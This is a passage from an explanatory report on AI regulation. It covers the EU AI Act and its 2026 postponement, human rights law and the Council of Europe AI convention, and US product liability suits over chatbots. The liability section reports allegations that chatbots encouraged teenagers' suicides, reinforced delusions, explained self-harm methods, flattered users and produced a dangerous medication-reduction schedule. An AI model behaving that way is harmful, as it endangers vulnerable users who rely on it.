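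The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the danger the model poses. Kaminski and Selbst cite the research group Epoch AI, which by 2025 had found about 20 models above the EU threshold. Only one exceeded 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order. The Commission may adjust the EU threshold as the technology changes.

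Enforcement also departs from the product model. General-purpose models need no conformity assessment or CE mark, and only the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises them. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require changes, usually after a "structured dialogue" with the developer. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

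Because no harmonised standard for these models existed, the AI Office convened independent experts to write a code of practice. More than a thousand people and organisations took part, but the model developers had privileged access to the latest drafts, and several American companies said they would not sign. The Commission and the member states' AI Board approved the code on 1 August 2025. Developers can demonstrate compliance by relying on the code or in another way. Kaminski and Selbst warn that if a later standard is stricter than the code, companies may keep following the code instead. In 2026 the EU stressed that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of compliance, so a developer that signs has less protection than a provider that follows a harmonised standard.

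Both regimes apply when someone turns a general-purpose model into a product for a high-risk use. If the supermarket chain adapted a general chatbot to rank CVs, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all the duties described above. The chatbot's maker would have to give it documentation, technical access and information about known failures. Under the 2026 amendment, however, the maker does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The maker could do this with a sentence in its terms of use, and the supermarket might then have the legal duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

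### Can a safe product violate a right?

Almada and Petit warn about combining product safety with fundamental rights because the two legal traditions are structured differently. *The EU AI Act* analyses the resulting difficulties through three themes: the pace of technology, how regulators see it, and institutional path dependence. The 2023 version described the second theme as "a mismatch between means and ends".

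Product safety is a matter of degree, and the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If an update to the recruitment tool halves the number of applicants it wrongly rejects because of their ethnicity, the product has become much safer, but an applicant it still rejects for that reason has the same grievance as before. As Kaminski and Selbst note, EU law usually depends on whether someone has violated a right, not on whether a measurable harm has reached a certain level.

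The contrast with rights law is only partial, because most rights allow proportionate restrictions. The European Union, for example, justified its 2026 ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material as a proportionate interference with freedom of expression. But whoever restricts a right must be able to justify the restriction, ultimately to a court. Under the AI Act, the provider decides what level of remaining risk is acceptable and records it in a file that the applicant will never see.

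Such harms are also hard to quantify, as Kaminski argued. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) observes that methods for managing risks to fundamental rights are less mature than those for health and safety, and urges regulators to learn quickly as they apply the Act.

Kaminski and Selbst go further and question whether some of these systems are products at all. They argue that the Act treats AI systems like lifts or children's toys, when many work more like bureaucratic decision-making processes. Whether a job applicant is treated fairly depends partly on the ranking software, but also on the criteria the employer chose, whether a recruiter reads the CVs at the bottom of the list, and whether anyone will reconsider a mistake. A faultless tool can therefore be part of an unfair procedure. A law about bureaucratic decisions would start with the applicant's right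 to reasons, a hearing and an appeal. The Act contains a right to an explanation and, for some deployers, a duty to assess the impact on rights, but legislators added both after data protection authorities had criticised the draft.

The paper *The European Union's AI Act* makes the related objection that the Act hands critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or effective redress.

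Defenders of the product model can answer that it uses existing expertise. The manufacturer knows the design best, and every member state already has authorities that can test goods and remove them from sale. This argument is convincing for AI in lifts and medical devices but weaker for AI in recruitment, though a member state can strengthen it by assigning oversight to its data protection authority.

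Legal certainty is another advantage. A provider that follows the standards knows before launch that it can sell in 27 countries, whereas a general duty to respect fundamental rights would leave it waiting for court judgments. But this advantage depends on the standards being ready, and by the summer of 2026 they were so late that the EU had postponed the rules.

Product law can also correct a product across the whole market at once, as a car recall does. When an authority orders a correction, every applicant benefits, including those who never learned that software had rejected them. Critics who want more individual claims still need to explain how to protect people who will never bring one.

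Finally, the applicant can also rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, data protection law and equality law, and Kaminski and Selbst accept that these laws partly justify the AI Act's approach. The legal scholar Pavlidis adds that rights serve as "legal thresholds and procedural triggers" within the Act. For instance, a risk to fundamental rights can make a system high-risk or oblige a provider to notify the authorities. This counters the claim that rights have no practical effect in the Act, but it only partly addresses Kaminski and Selbst's point that without a right to sue under the Act, fewer disputes about its meaning will reach the Court of Justice.

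### The 2026 postponement

The duties for recruitment tools were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and postponed the duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on systems that create intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
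| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, otherwise unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union justified the changes by saying that the standards, alternative specifications and guidance were late, and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment procedures. As a result, it said, companies faced higher costs than legislators had expected. It maintained that the changes would not reduce the level of protection.

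These reasons support the exoskeleton argument, since the EU in effect conceded that the high-risk rules could not work properly until someone had supplied their content. Kaminski and Selbst had also warned that amendments might gut the Act, but most of the high-risk requirements have survived so far. The delay still reduces protection while it lasts, and a transitional rule extends the effect. If a provider puts its recruitment tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the new duties will not apply to that tool until the provider significantly changes its design, and the provider can keep selling copies of the same version. Tools for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Most software changes often, which limits the loophole, but a company still has a reason to launch early and to describe later updates as minor.

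### Machinery moves to another law

A factory robot might have an AI component that stops its arm when a worker comes too close. Under the original Act, the manufacturer would have had to show in one assessment that the robot met both the EU's machinery rules and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. In 2026 the EU moved machinery to a different list in the Act, alongside aircraft and railways, so the high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

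The robot poses the same danger to the worker as before, but the manufacturer's duties will be set out in machinery law, and the authorities that enforce that law will check that they are met. The EU also clarified that software does not count as a safety component if it only makes the arm faster or more convenient to operate, unless its failure would endanger someone.

Industry argued that the change would avoid duplication. Machine builders already assess risks, document their designs and test their products under machinery law, and they did not want to repeat similar work under a second law with its own vocabulary and standards. The amending regulation accepts that the two laws "might lead to overlaps". Yet elsewhere it describes the AI Act as complementing the product laws without duplicating them, because the Act deals with specific problems such as bias and unpredictable behaviour.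 It also notes that companies may include the AI checks in their existing procedures. If that is right, machine builders needed better guidance more than an exemption.

The EU did not move the other product sectors, but it gave them a more limited form of the same relief. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where a sector's own law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that the overlapping duties can be dropped.

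Trade unions objected that the move leaves a gap until 2028, during which people work beside AI-controlled machines without AI-specific safety rules. Ordinary machinery law still applies in the meantime. Most of the gap comes from the postponement rather than the move, since the high-risk rules for medical devices and other regulated products will not apply before August 2028 either. The move does make that date uncertain for machinery. If machinery had stayed on the first list, the AI Act's requirements would have applied to the robot automatically on 2 August 2028. Now the Commission has to write the requirements first, and they take effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments object.

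## Human rights law

Under the AI Act, the maker of a recruitment tool decides how much risk to applicants' rights is acceptable. Human rights law gives that decision to a court. The court hears the person whose right is at stake and makes the other side justify what it did, but the other side is nearly always a state.

### How a rights claim works

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) reduces a rights claim to three questions: which right is relevant, whether the conduct interferes with it, and whether the law allows a justification. Most of the argument over a claim usually concerns the justification. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Under the Convention, a state may restrict a right such as privacy only if the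 restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no justification.

A Dutch court worked through these steps in February 2020 in a case about SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare and tax fraud. SyRI combined different public bodies' records, such as those on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts, applied a risk model to them, and produced reports on people officials might want to investigate. The government kept the model secret and did not tell people that SyRI had flagged them. Several civil society organisations, a trade union and two well-known writers brought the case.

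The District Court of The Hague found that SyRI interfered with the right to respect for private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and did not object in principle to using new technology for it. It did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to count as a basis in law, because SyRI failed the proportionality test anyway. The court held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance, because nobody outside the government could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated against the poorer neighbourhoods where officials had used it. It declared the provisions behind SyRI to have no binding force. The government did not appeal and stopped using the system.

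The judges did not have to find that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, and they did not set a maximum lawful error rate, as a product standard might.

### From states to companies

If a supermarket's software discriminates, an applicant cannot take the supermarket to the European Court of Human Rights, because individuals can complain there only about states. But states must also protect people from one another, so human rights law applies to companies indirectly.

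Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, lost his job in 2007 after his employer read messages on a chat account he had opened for work. He lost in the Romanian courts and then brought a case against Romania at the European Court of Human Rights. In 2017 the court ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania had violated his right to private life, because the Romanian judges had not properly examined whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring. He received his costs but no damages, and the company was not a party to the case.

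National law can give people a more direct way to bring claims against companies than international human rights law does. Bajgar and Horenovsky note that constitutional rights bind private parties directly in some countries, mainly in Europe. Equality and data protection laws also allow claims against companies.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies directly but do not bind them. Under the principles, a company should adopt a public human rights policy, carry out due diligence and help repair any harm it causes or contributes to. Due diligence means finding out whom the business might harm, acting on the findings, checking whether the action worked and reporting what was done.

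This responsibility extends to harm that business partners cause with a company's products. If a recruitment tool built on a developer's language model discriminates, the developer should press the tool's maker to fix it, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. A company that cannot deal with every problem at once should start with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. A developer that applied these criteria would rank catastrophic risks near the top, but no court can order it to follow the Principles.

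### The Framework Convention on AI

In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI and covers the technology's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members helped negotiate it.

According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), the convention is meant to make existing human rights obligations effective where AI is involved. It creates no new human rights. States must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a government that considers its present laws sufficient may not have to change them.

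Under Article 3, the convention applies fully to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf, so it would cover both a ministry that ran a system like SyRI and a contractor that ran it for the ministry. Each state must also address the risks from other private activity, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary measures, according to the explanatory report. Each state must declare its choice and may change it at any time.

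The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* traces the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to its origin in the Council of Europe. The treaty's compromise does cover companies, but a state that relies on voluntary codes can claim to comply. The Dutch government's treaty database records that Norway chose to apply the obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

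Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence at all, and neither does the Council of Europe's founding statute. It does cover ordinary police work, unless national security is at stake, and dual-use systems when they are intended for purposes other than national security. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt unless the testing could interfere with rights.

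Under Articles 14 and 15, states must provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, but only as far as their existing international obligations require and their own legal systems allow. People must be able to complain to an authority and must have enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed. A system as secret as SyRI would have trouble meeting the information requirement.

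Article 16 requires states to have measures to identify, prevent and reduce AI risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must account for the severity and likelihood of harm, continue throughout an AI system's life and, where appropriate, include the views of people whose rights may be harmed. States must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban, though the convention itself does not ban any.

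No court enforces the convention. Under Articles 23 and 24, the parties meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations and help to settle disputes amicably, and each party reports to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. Article 26 requires each party to have independent domestic oversight, and Article 29 leaves disputes between parties to negotiation or other peaceful means. The lack of a court matters less for European states, because a victim can still bring a claim under the 1950 convention to the European Court of Human Rights. That court has no jurisdiction over Canada, Japan or the United States.

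By late October 2026, according to Overheid.nl, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it. The convention enters into force three to four months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five are from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. The convention therefore cannot enter into force before 2027. In September, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) announced a conference to discuss, among other things, Switzerland's path to ratification.

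### The "Brussels side effect"

Unlike the EU, the Council of Europe was free to write general rules on fundamental rights, and its convention could have provided the protection that the AI Act lacks. Before the text was final, some legal scholars argued that the EU was preventing this by making the convention resemble the Act.

Their argument starts from the "Brussels Effect", in which companies often follow EU rules worldwide because the EU market is too large to leave and separate product versions cost too much. Other governments may then copy the rules. If the AI Act spreads this way, its weaknesses spread with it, and countries that could have written a rights law end up with a product law instead. The scholars call this a "Brussels side effect".

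The EU could influence the convention more directly through the negotiations. In November 2022 the EU's governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate for the Union. Its draft instructions were to seek a risk-based treaty that was fully compatible with the AI Act and gave a significant role to technical standards and certification. The 27 EU countries also make up more than half the members of the Council of Europe. EU leaders later presented the treaty as spreading the EU's approach abroad. When the Union signed, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wrote that the AI Act "goes global", as Eunews reported. In its proposal to conclude the convention, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025), the Commission described the Act as setting a global standard.

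The final text only partly supports the argument. It calls for states to match their measures to the severity and probability of harm, which is close to the AI Act's definition of risk. But the text has no list of high-risk uses and no conformity assessment, and its principles cover every AI system within its scope. The AI Act is also unlikely to explain the weak rule on private companies, since the Act regulates companies in detail.

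The argument is stronger on how the EU will implement the convention. In the declaration attached to its ratification, the EU undertook to apply the convention's obligations to private actors through the AI Act, adding that other EU laws may contribute. De Conca, in *Retroactive Implementation*, considers the Act the wrong instrument because it predates the convention, relies on technical standards and offers few remedies. De Conca also argues that product safety law should deal only with hazards that technical and procedural measures can fix.

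The European Parliament consented to the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, eight days after its negotiators agreed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. This timing adds to the problem because the EU promised to protect rights through rules that mostly do not apply until December 2027.

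### The rights that remain in the AI Act

The AI Act contains some rights protection of its own. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A city council that used software to rank job applicants would have to do an assessment, but a supermarket using the same software would not.

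The council would describe how it planned to use the tool, for how long and how often, and which groups the tool would affect. It would set out the specific risks to those groups, how people would oversee the tool, and what it would do if something went wrong, including how people could complain. It would send the results to the market surveillance authority. The authority does not have to approve them, and Article 27 does not expressly require the council to abandon a tool with serious remaining risks.

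Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, point out that a deployer could reduce a risk assessment to checking which legal obligations it might break, which protects rights only indirectly. They propose assessing an AI system's effect on rights directly and weighing competing rights against each other, much as a court does when it tests proportionality. They also doubt that companies, especially small ones, are ready to apply broad rights and values themselves.

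The 2026 amendments kept Article 27 with one change, which lets deployers refer to the assessment that data protection law already requires, where the two overlap. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, accepts that this can avoid duplication but warns that deployers may use it to skip the wider assessment. The groups argue that data protection assessments tend in practice to concentrate on data security, while an AI system can harm people through its design or through automation itself. If the council's tool rejected everyone with a gap in their employment, for example, it would disadvantage parents and people who had been ill, even if the council stored their CVs securely.

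Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 27, Article 86 covers the supermarket, so a rejected applicant could learn that the software had ranked them 240th out of 300 and that nobody had read their CV. That might help them bring a claim under equality law.

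Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the Act does not entitle them to a decision on their own case. Article 77 covers national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Under the 2026 amendments, these bodies obtain companies' documents through the market surveillance authority, although they keep any direct powers they have under other laws. EDRi expects this extra step to delay and weaken their oversight, particularly of the police and migration authorities.

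### The comparison with data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since 2018, gives individuals much more power than the AI Act does. Both laws regulate companies, and public authorities enforce both. But the GDPR rests on a treaty article about personal data protection, which is a fundamental right in the EU, and people affected by a violation can enforce the regulation themselves.

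| What an affected person can do | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Complain to an authority | Yes, but with no right to a decision on the case | Yes, and the authority must handle the complaint and report the outcome |
| Challenge the authority in court | Only if national law allows it | Yes |
| Sue the company for breaking the rules | No | Yes |
| Claim compensation | Only under other laws | Yes, including for non-financial harm |
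| Obtain an explanation | Yes, for most listed high-risk uses | Yes, for automated decisions based on personal data |

A German case shows how these rights work together. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it described the method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. When the data protection authority of the state of Hesse refused to act on her complaint, she sued the authority. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the GDPR.

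SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR generally prohibits such decisions unless a law authorises them, a contract makes them necessary or the person explicitly consents. One rejected borrower brought the case, but the Court's interpretation binds courts throughout the EU and could extend to recruitment software if employers rely heavily on its rankings.

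The AI Act gives the applicant no comparable route, so the cases about it that reach the Court of Justice may come mainly from companies challenging a fine or an order to withdraw a product.

The GDPR has gaps as well. It applies only to personal data, and its rule on automated decisions covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Enforcement has been slow. EDRi fears that a second EU package, the Data Omnibus, will narrow what counts as personal data, which would weaken the parts of the AI Act that borrow the GDPR's concepts.

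### Harm without a victim

Many of the harms people expect from AI, such as a gradual decline in the reliability of public debate, have no individual claimant like the woman in the SCHUFA case, who was refused a loan. Article 5 of the Framework Convention requires states to protect democratic processes and people's ability to form opinions freely. But Article 14 provides remedies only for violations of human rights, so nobody can go to court to enforce the Article 5 duty against such a decline.

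The European Court of Human Rights accepts complaints from individuals only if they are victims of a violation, not if they complain on behalf of the public at large. People who have not been born cannot be victims, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to complain.

Small probabilities cause another difficulty, because a court that looks at one applicant at a time would see a small chance of catastrophe as an ordinary risk. Suppose an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone on earth. That would average over 800,000 deaths a year, yet each person could show only a 1 in 10,000 risk to their own life, roughly an American's yearly chance of dying on the road.

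The right to life requires states to act before anyone dies. In April 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby slum dwellings, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of this danger two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. A state must regulate the licensing, operation, safety and supervision of any dangerous activity, public or private, in a way that effectively protects the people at risk. If training a very powerful AI model is a dangerous activity, a state that lets companies do it without supervision is arguably already breaching this duty.

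The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, went further in 2018, stating that a country can violate the right to life by failing to address a reasonably foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. It is hard to enforce this duty against the countries with the leading AI developers, because the United States is a party to the treaty but does not allow individuals to complain to the committee, and China has never ratified it.

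Climate litigation shows how far a court might go in holding a state responsible for doing too little about a risk. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), four older women and an association with more than 2,000 members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the women's complaints because none was affected severely enough to count as a victim. But it heard the association's complaint and found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because the country had not properly quantified its limits on emissions.

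A similar association could bring a case about AI, but it would face two obstacles. The court cited the special features of climate change to justify its generous approach to associations, and it relied on a broad scientific consensus about the causes and the damage. No comparable consensus exists on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Even a successful claim would probably oblige a state to regulate and supervise AI, with wide discretion over how.

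### Negative rights as a safety constraint

Bajgar and Horenovsky propose using rights much earlier, inside the AI system itself. They argue that future AI systems will need general principles about what to avoid, because they will meet situations that no list of specific rules covers. They consider "human values" too disputed and favor negative human rights, which protect people from interference. These have wider support than positive rights, which entitle people to things such as health care. They also apply to every AI system, since all should refrain from killing people, torturing them or destroying their property, whereas not all need to provide pensions.

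States would agree on a list of protected rights in an international convention, and an adjudication body would interpret it. An action would comply with human rights if that body would rule that it did. This turns a philosophical question into a prediction task. Developers could train a system on past judgments and other legal material to estimate how the body would rule on a plan, and the system would discard plans that the body would probably reject. This constraint would take priority over the owner's goals. The proposal covers only civilian systems.

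The proposal's main attraction is that it doesn't require agreement on why rights matter. A religious state and a secular one may both forbid killing, for different reasons. Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that even authoritarian governments do not want AI systems violating rights in their streets. Their claim is plausible for the right to life but much less so for privacy, since governments use AI for surveillance.

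Predicting judgments may also fail in the situations that matter most. Courts have mostly ruled on what people and governments did, and a capable AI system might find a plan unlike anything in the case law. A model that predicts well on old cases could be wrong about that plan without anyone noticing. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that they offer no concrete technical solution and that some of their arguments assume AI systems can predict the effects of their actions well.

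Their treatment of uncertainty raises a further problem. Almost any action carries some tiny risk of violating a right, so an absolute prohibition would stop the system from doing almost anything. They answer that the law attaches a very high but finite penalty to a violation, which a system can include in an ordinary expected-value calculation. If the penalty is €1 billion and the chance of a violation is one in a million, the expected cost is €1,000, and the system will go ahead with a plan that earns more than that.

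A penalty based on what the owner can afford to lose may be acceptable for a delivery robot that might damage a fence. For a plan that might kill millions of people, it is far too small, and it may never be paid if the courts do not survive. A fixed limit on the probability of such a violation would avoid this problem, but existing human rights law does not supply a number, so someone would have to set one.

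## Product liability

Human rights law mostly applies to AI companies through the state, whereas a product liability claim is brought directly against the company. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the company was careless. In the United States, much of the litigation over chatbots depends on whether a chatbot is a product. EU legislation has largely settled that question for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

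### What a claimant must prove

A claimant has to show that the thing at issue is a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of damage. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a California suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died. They allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce her anti-seizure medication. Damage is easy to establish in this case, but the parents also have to show that the schedule, rather than her illness or another cause, led to her death, and that ChatGPT was defective because it could produce such a schedule.

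American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a hairline crack that makes a bottle explode. This kind rarely applies to AI, because every user of a model gets the same software. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every copy has it. The third kind is failure to warn, where the maker does not tell users about a danger that isn't obvious.

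Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the benefits of the design against its dangers. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most American courts now apply some form of risk-utility test. An influential 1998 summary of the law proposed that claimants should also have to identify a reasonable alternative design, but courts have not widely adopted this requirement. California allows either of the two main tests. Under its risk-utility test, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

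The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, rely on the consumer expectations test. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. But it is hard to say what people expected of a product that had existed for less than three years. A jury using the risk-utility test might instead compare ChatGPT with a version that ended any conversation in which a user described a suicide plan. That version would be cheap to build, but it would also cut off novelists writing about suicide and people who might be helped by talking.

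A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew or should have known. In April 2026 OpenAI asked a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to pause a wrongful-death case over a murder-suicide while California's state courts dealt with similar claims. Seeborg refused, partly because what a company knows about the risk of self-harm may differ from what it knows about the risk of harm to others, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. The duty to warn can also continue after sale. Sharkey notes that drug makers must keep watching for new dangers once patients use a drug, and argues that AI developers likewise can't stop at pre-release tests.

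### Product or service?

Strict liability covers only products. Someone injured by a service must normally prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Courts drew this line to protect doctors, architects and other professionals, who use their judgement for each client and cannot guarantee a result. A manufacturer, by contrast, uses the same design for every customer, can test it before sale, and can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers.

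Courts have been especially reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable because strict product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments, and suggested that faulty software might also qualify. Still, courts have traditionally hesitated to apply strict liability to software, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* notes.

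A chatbot is like a manufactured good in that one company designs it for millions of people and no employee exercises judgement over a particular answer. It is like a service in that users often pay a subscription and receive advice. The parents of the woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. This allegation may strengthen their argument that the chatbot was dangerous, but it may also weaken a claim for strict liability because it describes a professional service.

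Sharkey would let a claim proceed if a technology exposes society to grave, widespread harm, whether or not it is tangible. Courts have extended liability in this way before, first for cars and then for mass-produced goods. But this definition of a product is too broad, since a badly run bank can also cause widespread harm without selling a product. The original reasons for strict liability give a narrower test, which a chatbot with one design for all its users seems to meet.

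Whether AI counts as a product matters less for design claims than the effort spent on the question suggests. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the California court in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about addictive social media, declined to extend product liability to the platforms. The jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. A risk-utility test also resembles negligence, because both depend on whether the benefits of a safer choice outweighed its drawbacks. Product status gives claimants other advantages, such as shifting the burden of proof in California and allowing claims against component makers.

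### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a boy from Florida, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. The app offers conversations with invented characters. He allegedly fell in love with a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* and took its replies as encouragement to end his life. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

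On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to proceed. Judges assume at this stage that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused the death. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

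The defendants also argued that the First Amendment gives users a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, as the Free Speech Center reports, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". Courthouse News quotes her as saying that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech.

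Google remained in the case as an alleged component manufacturer because Garcia claimed that the underlying model originated at Google and that Google helped build it into the app. Conway also found it plausible that Google knew the product was defective. Google employees had allegedly warned in 2021 that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text.

The legal scholar Eric Goldman thinks almost all of this is wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that product liability should never cover intangible things, that words are obviously speech, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing its content. He fears that anyone who supplies a model to another company could become liable for whatever that company does with it. FIRE, a free speech organisation, also objected that the ruling broke with the tradition of applying the First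 Amendment to new media.

Goldman's criticism applies strongly to a claim that a chatbot was too flattering, because the alleged defect is what the chatbot wrote. A reporting button or a limit on hours of use is easier to separate from the content. Goldman also argued that a missing age check could not be a defect, because the First Amendment barred the government from requiring age checks online. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, so at least some of these requirements are lawful.

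Garcia continued to attribute the harm to design. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Garcia (2025) criticised a memory feature that captures "a psychiatric profile" of children. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families without disclosing the terms. No jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to reject.

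### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the private injury suits now target OpenAI. In February 2026 the California Superior Court brought twelve of them together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), though that title does not establish that ChatGPT is a product. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and explained methods of self-harm, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By June more than 20 suits were pending against the company, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026).

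Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more lawsuits in San Francisco in October, which they expect to join the coordinated cases. One concerns the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Several state attorneys general have also sued, mainly over safety claims they consider deceptive.

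Three other suits concern the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people. The claimants allege that ChatGPT helped or encouraged him. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss all three suits. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one", and that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has also argued that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of one victim has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

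*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) shows how far that reply might go. A federal appeals court allowed relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, a concession OpenAI has not made. But a chatbot, unlike a book, responds to its user and can receive clear signs of what that user is planning. The logs of the attacker's conversations may therefore matter more than whether information is a product.

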